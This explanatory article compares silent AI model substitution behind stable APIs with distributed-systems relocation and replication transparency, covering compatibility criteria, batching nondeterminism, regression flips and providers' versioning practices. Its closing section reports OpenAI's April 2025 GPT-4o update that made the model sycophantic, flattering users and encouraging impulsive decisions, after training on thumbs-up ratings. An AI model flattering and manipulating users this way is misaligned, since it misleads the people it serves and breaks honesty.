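# Silent model substitution behind a stable API: the comparison with relocation and replication transparency

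## What distributed systems hide from their users

Silent model substitution happens when a provider answers a request with a different AI model from the one the customer has reason to expect, without telling the customer. It is possible because most people and companies that use large AI models do not run them. The developer or a hosting company runs the model in a data centre, and the customer's program reaches it over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of rules for sending requests and reading replies. Those rules can stay the same for years while the systems behind them change.

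Engineers of distributed systems (programs that run across several networked computers) have for decades separated the interface users see from the system behind it. They have precise terms for what this hides: where a service runs, whether it has moved, and how many copies of it are running. AI providers use much the same machinery when they put a new model behind an old name. Whether the engineering concepts also cover this substitution depends on exactly what each one guarantees.

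### One request and its parts

In the sample request that Anthropic's *Get started with Claude* offers to new developers, a program sends a question to the path `/v1/messages` on Anthropic's API server and names the model `claude-opus-4-8`. The fixed network address is the *endpoint*, and the string that names the model is the *model identifier*. The reply also carries a model identifier, in a field that Anthropic describes as "The model that handled the request." Neither the endpoint nor the identifier in the request specifies the city, the machine or the number of machines involved.

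Some identifiers are *snapshots*. Each names one fixed version of a model, and the provider promises not to change which version the name refers to. Others are *aliases*, which the provider may point to a different model later. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Customers have to look up whether a name is fixed, because its form is a poor guide. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that undated identifiers from the Claude 4.6 generation onward are also snapshots, and that developers commonly mistake them for aliases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists `gpt-6-astra` as both the model's identifier and its default snapshot, but according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), `gpt-5.6` is an alias that sends requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Google re-points names such as `gemini-flash-latest` with every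 new release. Its tables list model identifiers in a column headed "Endpoint", but here an endpoint is always the address.

Even a snapshot does not fix everything that shapes a model's answers. Anthropic promises not to update the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the configuration behind an existing identifier. But it warns on the same page that the components around the model can change: the request router, the safety classifiers that screen traffic, and the sampling logic that picks each next token from the model's probabilities. These updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged identifier. The *served system* is everything that shapes an answer: weights, numerical precision, system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), safety classifiers, sampling settings, routing and hardware.

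### Six things a system can hide

The word "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this area. A company is transparent to the public when it lets outsiders see what it does, whereas a mechanism in a distributed system is transparent when users do not see it at all. An operator that moves a service to another building without any user noticing has achieved transparency in the engineering sense without telling anyone about the move. Here, *distribution transparency* means hiding from users how a system is spread over machines, and *disclosure* means openness to the public.

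The standard definitions come from the Reference Model of Open Distributed Processing, a framework developed jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and the ITU. *RM-ODP* (Linington, 1995) describes its architecture, and the current wording is in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Open distributed processing — Reference model* (2009). The model's building blocks are objects, which can be anything from a file server to a payroll program. An object keeps its own internal state and interacts with other objects only through its interfaces. Before two objects can interact, an interface of one must be joined to an interface of the other, and this join is called a binding.

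The standard defines eight distribution transparencies, six of which matter for the comparison with AI models. The other two concern switching objects off and on again, and coordinating transactions.

| Transparency | What it hides | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Differences in how machines represent data and call on a service | An office worker opens a file on a network drive with the same double-click as a file on the laptop |
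| Location | Where an interface is, when a program finds it and connects to it | A reader types a newspaper's web address without knowing which country the server stands in |
| Migration | From an object, the system's ability to move that object | A payroll program keeps running while the data centre shifts it to another machine overnight |
| Relocation | The move of an interface, from the interfaces already bound to it | A phone call carries on while the other person's train passes from one mast to the next |
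| Replication | The use of a group of behaviourally compatible objects to support one interface | Thousands of viewers press play on one film, and many stored copies supply it |
| Failure | From an object, the failure and possible recovery of other objects or of itself | A shop's server crashes, another takes over, and the shopper still gets an order confirmation |

Migration and relocation transparency both hide a program's move, but from different software. Suppose a data centre moves a payroll program while a bank's software has an open connection to it. Migration transparency means that the payroll program needs no code to handle its own move, while relocation transparency means that the bank's software needs no code to find the payroll program again. A customer of a model API is in the bank's position, so relocation is the closer parallel.

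In *ODP distribution transparency*, the clause of the standard's earlier edition that sets out the mechanisms, migration transparency also requires relocation transparency on every channel to the objects that move. Relocation transparency can be provided on its own, since a system can keep its clients' connections undisturbed even when the move is visible to the program being moved.

### How the hiding works

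To hide relocation, a distributed system gives every interface a relocator, a service that tracks where the interface is. When an object moves, the software that manages its machine sends the new location to the relocator. Components called binders, one at each end of the connection, exchange a little extra data to confirm that the connection still leads to the right place. If a binder detects a problem, such as a communication failure, it has the relocator check the old reference and then sets up the channel again. The client's program makes one call and gets one answer, perhaps slightly late. The internet's domain name system works in a similar way. When a website's owner moves it to a new numerical address, browsers look up the name again, and readers keep typing the same name.

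Replication has the further requirement that several copies behave as one object. In a common arrangement, clients talk only to a front end, which sends every change to all copies in the same order and can then let any up-to-date copy answer a query. A copy that has missed a change must stay out of service until it has caught up. Otherwise two customers of a bank could ask for the same balance and get different figures. In the standard, a replication function coordinates the copies according to a written specification of how available and how fast the replicated object has to be. Replication also depends on relocation transparency, since a client may have to switch from one copy to another partway through its work.

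The standard offers three ways to hide failures. A designer can place the object on infrastructure that prevents them, save the object's state at intervals and restore it after a crash, or keep replicas. Whichever method the designer picks, a "stability schema" specifies the failure modes that the object will not exhibit, so any other failure may still reach the user.

### Selective, and only between compatible copies

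ISO/IEC states that "Distribution transparency is selective", and much of the framework follows from this principle. The framework does not require designers to hide everything. According to Linington, designers choose which transparencies to assume and whether each applies throughout a system or only at particular interfaces. In the supported combinations listed in the earlier edition, designers start with access and location transparency, can add relocation transparency, and can then add migration or failure transparency.

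The ISO/IEC standard has a separate layer for specifying a system's purpose and policies, and it notes that these policies may also limit the transparencies chosen in lower layers. Its example leads to more hiding, since a policy against single points of hardware failure might require migration transparency for every object. But the same layer also includes environment contracts, such as safety requirements, legislative requirements and codes of practice, so a rule that certain changes must stay visible would fit the existing framework.

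Model APIs already offer this kind of selective transparency for location. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, two cloud services that host Claude, AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, have let customers choose between global endpoints, which send a request wherever there is capacity, and regional endpoints, which guarantee a geographic region. In August 2026, OpenAI began letting customers choose regional processing for a single request. Customers can therefore let the service hide the location if they care only about uptime, or decline if they have to keep their data in Europe. This goes further than the standard, in which the system's designer makes the choice.

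Replication transparency is defined as hiding the use of a group of "mutually behaviourally compatible objects". Objects are behaviourally compatible, roughly, if one can replace another without a detectable difference to its surroundings, judged by a stated set of criteria. The definition therefore covers hiding the fact that there are many objects, but not hiding differences between them. If a front end spread requests over objects that behaved differently by the agreed criteria, the arrangement would fall outside the definition, even if clients never found out.

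The definition of relocation transparency has no such clause, presumably because the simplest case is one interface that moves without otherwise changing. Linington describes relocation a little more broadly, as letting a system keep operating through the "migration or replacement" of objects. After a replacement, a different object may be answering, so the question of whether the new object is like the old one applies to relocation too.

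### Should programmers see the difference?

The main reason to hide the details of a distributed system is to save programmers work. Every distributed application has to deal with heterogeneous machines, independent failures and shifting locations, and without standard mechanisms every programmer would have to solve these problems again. *Failure Transparency in Stateful Dataflow Systems (Technical Report)* (2024) makes this argument for failures in large data-processing systems. Recovery may or may not be visible to the user, whereas failure transparency hides both failures and recovery, which greatly simplifies programming. *Towards a Periodic Table of Computer System Design Principles* (2025) still lists location transparency, in which clients work through uniform names, as a basic principle.

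A second benefit is easier maintenance. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) describes this benefit while arguing against the view that promises it. In that view, programs treat all objects alike, wherever they are, so engineers can repair or upgrade one object at a time without worrying about the rest, provided that the interfaces stay constant. A model provider gains much the same benefit from a stable API.

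Waldo and colleagues at Sun Microsystems thought the vision was mistaken, because calling an object on another machine differs from calling one in the same program in four respects. The remote call was then four to five orders of magnitude slower. Pointers, which are addresses in one machine's memory, are not valid on another machine. Parts of a distributed system can fail while the rest keeps running. Calls arrive from many places at once, and no single operating system puts them in order. Waldo and colleagues conceded that engineers might one day mask the differences in speed and memory, but they doubted that masking partial failure and concurrency was even logically possible. When a remote machine stops answering, the caller cannot tell whether the machine or only the network link to it has failed, and no central component can report which it was.

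"A Note on Distributed Computing" gives the example of a programmer who buys a well-tested queue, a component that holds jobs until another program is ready for them. The application keeps crashing on time-outs, so the programmer makes it retry each request until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but now some jobs run two, three or four times, because a time-out does not reveal whether the original request got through. The vendor cannot fix this by building a better queue behind the same interface, because the queue would need an ID on each request to recognise duplicates, and the standard interface has no place for one.

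Sun's own network file system, NFS, is an example. Its designers kept the commands that programs used for local disks, although the files were now on a server that could become unreachable. Administrators had two ways to handle this. With "soft mounts", programs received errors they had not been written to handle and could easily corrupt files. With "hard mounts", programs froze until the server came back, so one crash could stop many workstations. Hard mounts had become almost universal by 1994. Waldo and colleagues called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet produced, but they thought that hiding the network had confined it to fairly small groups of centrally managed machines.

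For objects that run separately on one machine, "A Note on Distributed Computing" welcomes the freedom to replace one implementation behind an interface with another without affecting other parts of the system. It opposes hiding differences that a correct caller has to act on. In its queue example, the programmer has to know that a request that timed out may have succeeded, but nothing in the interface can convey this.

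Later work has mostly argued about where to draw that line. *Introduction to Distributed Systems* (2009) counts failure transparency among the goals of the field but concedes that full failure transparency is generally unfeasible because networks are unreliable. *Simplified Distributed Programming with Micro Objects* (2010) sides with the critics, arguing that distribution should be "apparent", with clear rules about what it means, because nobody can guarantee that a remote instruction will succeed. The programming language Oz, as *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes it, takes a middle course. Oz hides from a program whether an object is local or remote, but every object produces a stream of events reporting its faults, which the program can monitor.

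A model API could make a similar division, and to a small extent already does, since the reply has a field for the model's name. The other fields in Anthropic's sample reply hold the text, a message ID, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens used. None of them shows the state of the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic.

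## When one system can stand in for another

Whether a model update counts as relocation or replication depends on what has to stay the same when one object takes another's place.

### Compatible by which criteria?

*Specification concepts*, a clause in Part 2 of the reference model standard, ISO/IEC 10746, defines behavioural compatibility relative to a set of criteria. When one object replaces another, the environment (everything that interacts with the object) must be unable to detect the replacement using those criteria alone. The clause does not set the criteria, because they depend on the specification language and the theory of testing in use.

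Two models can be judged compatible only against stated criteria. Almost any chat model can replace another if it only has to accept the same requests and reply in the same format. But even a new version of the same model may fail if it has to refuse exactly the same dangerous requests.

The criteria usually limit what the environment may do. For example, a test might send only the requests that the old object was built for. A newer file server that handles all of these identically and adds some commands would pass, but the old server could not replace the new one for a client that uses the added commands. Compatibility therefore may not hold in both directions, and it may be lost over a series of replacements. If a company accepts any new model that scores within one point of the previous one on its in-house test, five updates in a row could each lose a point and pass, leaving the last model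 five points below the first.

A replacement may also need adjustment before it fits, such as hiding extra parameters from the client. The standard calls this "coerced" compatibility. A provider does something similar if it rewrites a new model's system prompt so that the answers keep the old model's format.

### Replicas, queues and stacks

For ordinary software, the strictest account of what a replacement must preserve concerns replicated state machines. A state machine is a program with stored values and commands that change or report them. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) requires that the requests a state machine handles, and their order, fully determine its outputs, regardless of the time of day or anything else happening on the machines. Copies that start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order therefore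 produce the same outputs. For example, if two copies of a memory receive commands to write 16.2 to location 100 and then read that location, both return 16.2, so the client can use either answer.

Identical outputs also make it possible to outvote faulty copies by taking the majority output. Schneider's design needs 2*t* + 1 copies to survive *t* that give arbitrary wrong answers, so five copies can tolerate two bad ones. If two copies of a language model phrased the same correct answer differently, their outputs would be counted as votes for different answers.

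When requests from different clients to the same object overlap, it is less obvious which results are correct. Herlihy and Wing proposed in *Linearizability* (1990) that each operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between its call and its reply, in an order that the object's specification allows. Suppose one process adds *x* to a first-in, first-out queue and finishes before another process adds *y*. If the next removal returns *y*, the queue is not linearizable, but if the two additions had overlapped, either order would have been acceptable.

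An alias can also fail to be linearizable, because it works like a stored value that the provider overwrites. Suppose a provider points an alias to a new model, but some servers switch later than others. A customer's first request could then reach the new model and the next one the old model, which linearizability does not allow.

Herlihy and Wing's condition relies on a specification of the object. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), used the specification alone to decide whether objects of one type can replace objects of another. They can do so only if every property that follows from the old type's specification also holds for the new objects. Offering the same commands is not enough. A stack and a queue may both have `put` and `get`, but after putting in 1 and then 2, `get` returns 2 from the stack and 1 from the queue.

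A replacement may still behave differently where the specification allows it. Liskov and Wing's example is a bag, a collection whose `get` command removes an arbitrary element. A stack can stand in for a bag because it always removes the newest element, which the bag's specification permits. The rule also covers how an object may change over time. An array cannot replace a sequence, because users of a sequence expect it not to change. An alias cannot replace a snapshot for the same reason, even while both point to the same weights.

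### Four kinds of sameness for a model

A language model rarely has one correct output for each input. Given a prompt x, the served system assigns a probability P(y|x) to every possible answer y and then draws one. Two systems can match more or less closely:

| Level | Condition | What can still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical bits | The same prompt and random seed always give exactly the same output | Nothing in the answers |
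| Equal distributions | For every prompt, each possible answer has the same probability under both systems | Any single pair of answers |
| Equal scores on a task | On each prompt in the task, both systems give a passing answer equally often | Wording, tone and everything outside the task |
| Equal average scores | Both systems pass equally often when averaged over the task's prompts | Which prompts they pass |

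Each level implies the ones below it, but not the ones above it. For example, if a task has two prompts, and the old model always passes only the first while the new model always passes only the second, both average 50% but their results differ on every prompt.

Schneider's replicas meet the first level. For language models, replication transparency could reasonably require only the second. If two copies have equal output distributions, the answers give a customer no information about which copy produced them, however many requests the customer sends.

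### Why identical weights can answer differently

Even two copies of the same model often fail to meet the first level. The most familiar reason is sampling, in which the system picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a repeated request usually gets a different text. Developers can turn sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the system take the most probable token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, in theory always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

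In practice, the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text.

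Thinking Machines found that results vary mainly because of batching. A server handles several customers' requests together, and its software picks an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. One customer's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, an outside influence that Schneider's condition excludes. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors for finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines ruled this out as the main cause because a graphics processor (GPU) that repeats a typical calculation on the same data gets exactly the same result.

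Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When it used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The software was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, taking 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

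Running the same model in batches can change its output. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran text through a small model both alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two leading candidates were almost level. When they ran the same text alone twice, nothing changed. Even rare changes add up over a long answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two settings. Fine-tuning the model to choose more decisively cut this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

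Numerical precision matters more than the exact batch size. In another run, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 45 with a finer 16-bit format and none with 32 bits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tried twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, all with greedy decoding. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. But the competition has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

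Exact repetition also has limited value, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which tests a method for making outputs agree across number formats, gives this warning.

Batching matters for safety if it can turn a refusal into an answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that it can, but rarely. In tests on three small models, automatic scoring suggested that the batch setting changed 0.51% of safety results. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of these cases by hand and found only 17 real changes. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. Across 15 models the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and twice as many changes went towards refusal as away from it. When Kadadekar re-ran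 55 suspect cases on the same hardware, 22 changed again with standard software and none did with batch-invariant software.

These results make bit-identical output a poor test of compatibility on most servers. Under the ISO/IEC definition, every object is compatible with itself, but a model whose answers vary with server load fails that test when compared with itself. A customer who gets different answers to the same prompt on different days therefore cannot conclude that the provider changed anything.

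### Two versions that both pass 90 of 100 tests

Equal average scores have the opposite weakness, because they can hide large changes. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each pass 90 of 100 safety tests. Their results could match on every test, if both fail the same ten, or differ on 20, if they have no failures in common. In general, if both fail *k* of the same tests, each fails 10 − *k* that the other passes, so their results differ on 20 − 2*k*.

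If two versions of a model each pass 90 of 100 tests and their failures are independent, the chance that exactly one of them fails a given test is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so they disagree on 18 tests on average. The real number is probably lower for most updates, since tests that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the next. Both scores are 90 in every case, so they don't show how many tests the versions disagree on.

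Half of these disagreements are tests that the old version passed and the new one fails. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such cases negative flips. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor, Qwen 3, answered "howler monkey". Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks analysed, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. The paper also looked for warning signs of negative flips, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities. Several helped on some tasks, but none was best for every task and every update.

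A simple way to measure such changes is the drift statistic that Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose for systems built on language models:

`D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]`

Here x is a request drawn at random from those the system is expected to handle, and g sorts the system's response into an outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the probability that the outcome changes. If g records a pass or a fail, D in the example lies between 0 and 0.20, and its expected value is 0.18 if failures are independent. A positive D isn't necessarily a problem, since the new outcomes may be better. D also depends on g. As Abbas and colleagues point out, if g records only whether the system answered, a right answer can become a wrong one while D stays at zero.

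Randomness can also make two runs of the same version differ. If a model refuses a certain prompt in 90% of runs, two runs disagree on it 18% of the time. To isolate the effect of an update, a tester has to compare D between versions with D between repeated runs of one version.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, made this kind of correction by asking each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The test covered two updates of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Yet accuracy changed by more than the noise between runs on 21% of the questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen. Llama's average gain was small because reliable improvements on 11.0% of the questions were largely offset by reliable declines on 10.3%. Despite their higher averages, Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law.

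Cacioli also compared the two Llama versions using one greedy run of each. This method missed 42% of the questions with a reliable change, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. The evidence for Qwen's losses is weaker than for the other results, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorated questions as Cacioli observed.

Answers can also change while the model's weights stay fixed. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines systems that search a document collection before answering, and measures how their answers change when the collection changes.

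### A move and an upgrade

Relocation changes where a system runs and replication changes which copy responds, but a model update changes the system itself. An operator that moves a payroll program wants it to calculate the same wages afterwards, whereas a developer releases a new model to get better answers, so its output distribution should differ from the old model's. It is therefore more useful to ask which differences are acceptable than whether the two distributions are equal.

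In ordinary software, the specification is supposed to settle whether one system can stand in for another. A queue's specification takes a few lines, and anyone can use it to check that a stack cannot replace a queue. A complete specification for a language model would have to state which answers are acceptable for every prompt, and nobody has one. Providers document the request format and publish general aims for how their models should behave, but these documents do not settle whether a new version may give a more cautious answer about the safe dose of a drug. *Properties of systems and objects*, another clause of Part 2, covers partial specifications like these and states that "the contract only extends to the specified behaviour". A new model can therefore satisfy the API's contract and still change the answers that customers pay for.

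The engineering definition of compatibility permits any set of criteria but offers no way to decide who sets them. A provider might use the criteria in its API reference and validly call any model that follows them compatible with the old one. A hospital that tested a model on 500 questions about drug interactions might instead use the answers to those questions, which the provider may never have seen.

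A closer parallel to a silent model change is an unannounced upgrade of software on a server. Suppose a payroll company replaces its tax calculator overnight. The next morning, customers log in at the same address and use the same interface, but some of the figures are different. Engineers would call this a new version of the calculator, not a move or another copy of the old one. They have long-standing ways of handling new versions, such as version numbers, release notes and regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did.

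### Ordinary services also change silently

One could object that a model update is just a software upgrade, too ordinary to worry about. Search engines adjust their rankings and banks retune their fraud filters without telling every user. Hyrum's law lends this objection some support. The Nordic APIs article *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* attributes the law to the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. According to the law, with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. Even a bug fix will then break something for someone, so a provider that had to announce every change that might matter would have to announce every change. The law also implies that written contracts never covered everything users rely on, so the gap in the specification is not unique to AI.

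A language model, however, leaves much more behaviour unspecified than a payroll program does, because its main output has no specification. Tax law fixes a payroll program's main output, and the unspecified behaviour is mostly in minor details, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message.

Users are also less likely to notice when a model substitution breaks something. Feathers argues in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that backward compatibility is rather easy for any project with users, because they complain when it breaks, usually soon. A program that expects a list and receives an error stops working, and its owner writes to the vendor. But someone who asks a model about the loudest animal and gets a fluent answer, "howler monkey", has no old answer to compare it with. A user who kept the old answer might still attribute the difference to ordinary variation between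 runs.

Silent changes are riskiest in services whose users cannot easily tell a worse output from a better one. Language models are the broadest example, and search engines are another. Search users don't complain about a better result they never saw, whereas people do complain when a fraud filter wrongly blocks their payments.

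## Changing the model behind a name over time

A provider can upgrade the model behind a name without any change to its customers' code. The provider keeps a table that maps names to versions and changes one entry. This resembles the mechanism that hides relocation.

### From a name to a version

Suppose a shop's program sends customers' questions to OpenAI and requests the model by the alias `gpt-5.6`. OpenAI's servers look up the alias, find that it stands for `gpt-5.6-sol`, and run that model. If OpenAI later assigns the alias to a different model, the shop's next request goes to that model. The shop's programmers don't change their code, and the reply arrives in the same format as before.

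The table does roughly the job of the relocator, which tracks where an interface has moved. But a relocator leads the client back to the interface it was using, whereas a provider changes an alias to send the client to another model. Programs usually resend the whole conversation with each request, so there is no lasting connection to repair. The provider can change the entry halfway through a conversation, and the new model then continues from answers that the old one wrote.

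The caller's code keeps working only if the new model accepts the same requests. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its models from Claude 4.7 onward return an error if a program sets the temperature to anything but the default. If an alias moved a program that sets the temperature to zero from a 4.6 model to a 4.7 model, the program's requests would start to fail, and its owner would notice.

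When the format stays the same, the caller may still be able to see the change in the reply. According to older OpenAI documentation, the reply to a request for an alias such as `gpt-3.5-turbo` includes the specific version used, for example `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106`. A program that logs this field has a record of every switch, but a developer who didn't log it has to reconstruct the history. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked when `gpt-4o` started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. A reply gave a hand-made list of aliases and their current targets, without dates. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only two of nine providers publish a central list of this kind.

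### Errors and redirects

Snapshots avoid these switches, but providers eventually retire them. The provider can then refuse requests for the old name or send them to another model.

| Arrangement | The caller's code | The answers | How the caller learns of a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alias | Keeps working | Change whenever the provider re-points the name | From a notice, or from the version named in the reply |
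| Snapshot in service | Keeps working | Come from the same weights throughout | The model does not change |
| Retirement with an error | Fails | Stop | From the failure, if the notice went unread |
| Retirement with a redirect | Keeps working | Change on the retirement date | From a notice, or from the reply if it names the new model |

When a provider retires a snapshot and redirects its requests to another model, the snapshot's name becomes an alias. This affects customers who chose a fixed version because they did not want the model to change, and those who missed the notice may not find out. Returning an error instead would be harder to miss, but it would also take down the customer's service, possibly at night and in a program whose author left the company years ago.

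Whether an error or a redirect is worse depends on what the program does. If it suggests titles for holiday photographs, its users are probably better off with a different model than with none. If it checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, after an error the pharmacist goes back to the reference book, while after a redirect the pharmacist gets answers from a model that nobody at the pharmacy has tested.

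### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

All three companies let customers choose a fixed model version. According to their documentation, they reject requests for retired models instead of redirecting them to another model. The companies differ in how much notice they give customers and in which model names they can reassign to a different model.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. After the shutdown date, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

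An OpenAI alias may stop working when its snapshot is shut down. In *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, a developer asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after the shutdown of `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, and whether switching to the alias was a safe way to migrate. OpenAI's schedule lists both names for shutdown on December 11, 2026, so a program that switched to the alias would still fail that day.

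OpenAI also defines compatibility more narrowly than many customers might assume. Its *Backward compatibility* lists changes in how models respond to prompts as backward-compatible, and advises developers who need consistency to use pinned versions and run their own tests. In the terms of the ISO/IEC definition, OpenAI's criteria cover the request format but not the answers.

Anthropic has largely stopped offering aliases, which are model names that it can point to a new snapshot. In 2025, it still offered them for its current models and usually moved them within a week of a new snapshot's release. Now only models from before the Claude 4.6 generation have aliases. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to retired models fail. On September 30, 2026, it announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, 61 days later.

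These dates hold only where Anthropic runs the service. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service have their own schedules. Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku until September 10, 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it.

Google offers both stable model names and "latest" aliases. It says that stable models "usually don't change" and that it emails customers two weeks before moving an alias. The alias can move to a stable, preview or experimental release. On May 19, 2026, Google released `gemini-3.5-flash` and pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to it, according to a copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026). On Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 (not found) error, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*.

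### DeepSeek's moving names

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has changed the models behind its names far more freely, and has publicly recorded the changes. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases behind the name `deepseek-chat` between May 2024 and December 2025, which is nineteen months by Abraham and Bucknall's count. The releases run from DeepSeek-V2-0517 to DeepSeek-V3.2 and include one change of generation, from V2 to V3 in December 2024.

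Some of DeepSeek's updates were large. In March 2025, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.6 to 59.4 while its name stayed the same. Other updates were more like fixes. A September 2025 release reduced the mixing of Chinese and English in answers, which users had complained about. In September 2024, DeepSeek merged its chat and programming models and kept `deepseek-coder` working as a second name for the merged model.

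In April 2026, DeepSeek introduced its V4 models and gave three months' notice that it would discontinue `deepseek-chat`. During those months, `deepseek-chat` pointed to V4-Flash, the eleventh model behind that name. The new names, `deepseek-v4-flash` and `deepseek-v4-pro`, included the generation, so they looked more like fixed versions, but the models behind them also changed. On July 31, DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Flash with an official release that had the same architecture and size but new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers.

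V4-Pro followed on August 13. DeepSeek (2026) told customers that model names "remain unchanged", so programs that had used the preview now reached the official release. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版突遭撤回*, a report from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, DeepSeek quietly posted the release on the evening of August 12 and withdrew the notices within a day, while the API documentation still listed the new version.

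In September, DeepSeek planned to go further and replace V4-Pro with a model from a different line. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), DeepSeek announced on September 9 that it would send all V4-Pro requests to the smaller V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. On September 10, it postponed the switch to September 14. According to DeepSeek (2026), tests by several parties had put V4.1-Flash ahead of V4-Pro on performance, cost, speed and total running time. Customers would also have paid the Flash price. IT之家 lists the price of a million output tokens outside peak hours as 13.5 yuan for V4-Pro and 4 yuan for V4.1-Flash, about 70% less.

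On September 11, DeepSeek dropped the plan. It wrote in its change log that it would keep serving V4-Pro after September 14, with billing unchanged, "in response to user demand". DeepSeek did not explain what users had objected to, but enough of them evidently preferred to keep paying more than three times as much for output from a model DeepSeek considered worse. Better benchmark scores would not have reassured a customer who had tuned prompts to V4-Pro, because an update that raises the average score can still make previously correct answers wrong.

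DeepSeek did not give V4-Flash customers the same reprieve. It retired the model on September 10 and temporarily routed its name to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture. In less than five months, `deepseek-v4-flash` had pointed to three different models. On October 17, DeepSeek also upgraded the model behind the newer name, `deepseek-flash`.

Whether a provider redirects a model name is separate from whether it announces the change. DeepSeek redirected names repeatedly, but it published the new version and the date. A provider can also silently change a safety classifier while the name still leads to the same weights. Announcements can also go out of date. In November 2026, DeepSeek's launch page for V4.1-Flash still said that all V4-Pro requests would go to the new model, two months after the company had abandoned that plan.

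### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave much less explanation when it released its best-known faulty update, a new version of GPT-4o that rolled out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published its own account a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had trained the update with an added reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for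 sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people who selected "GPT-4o" could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little detail.

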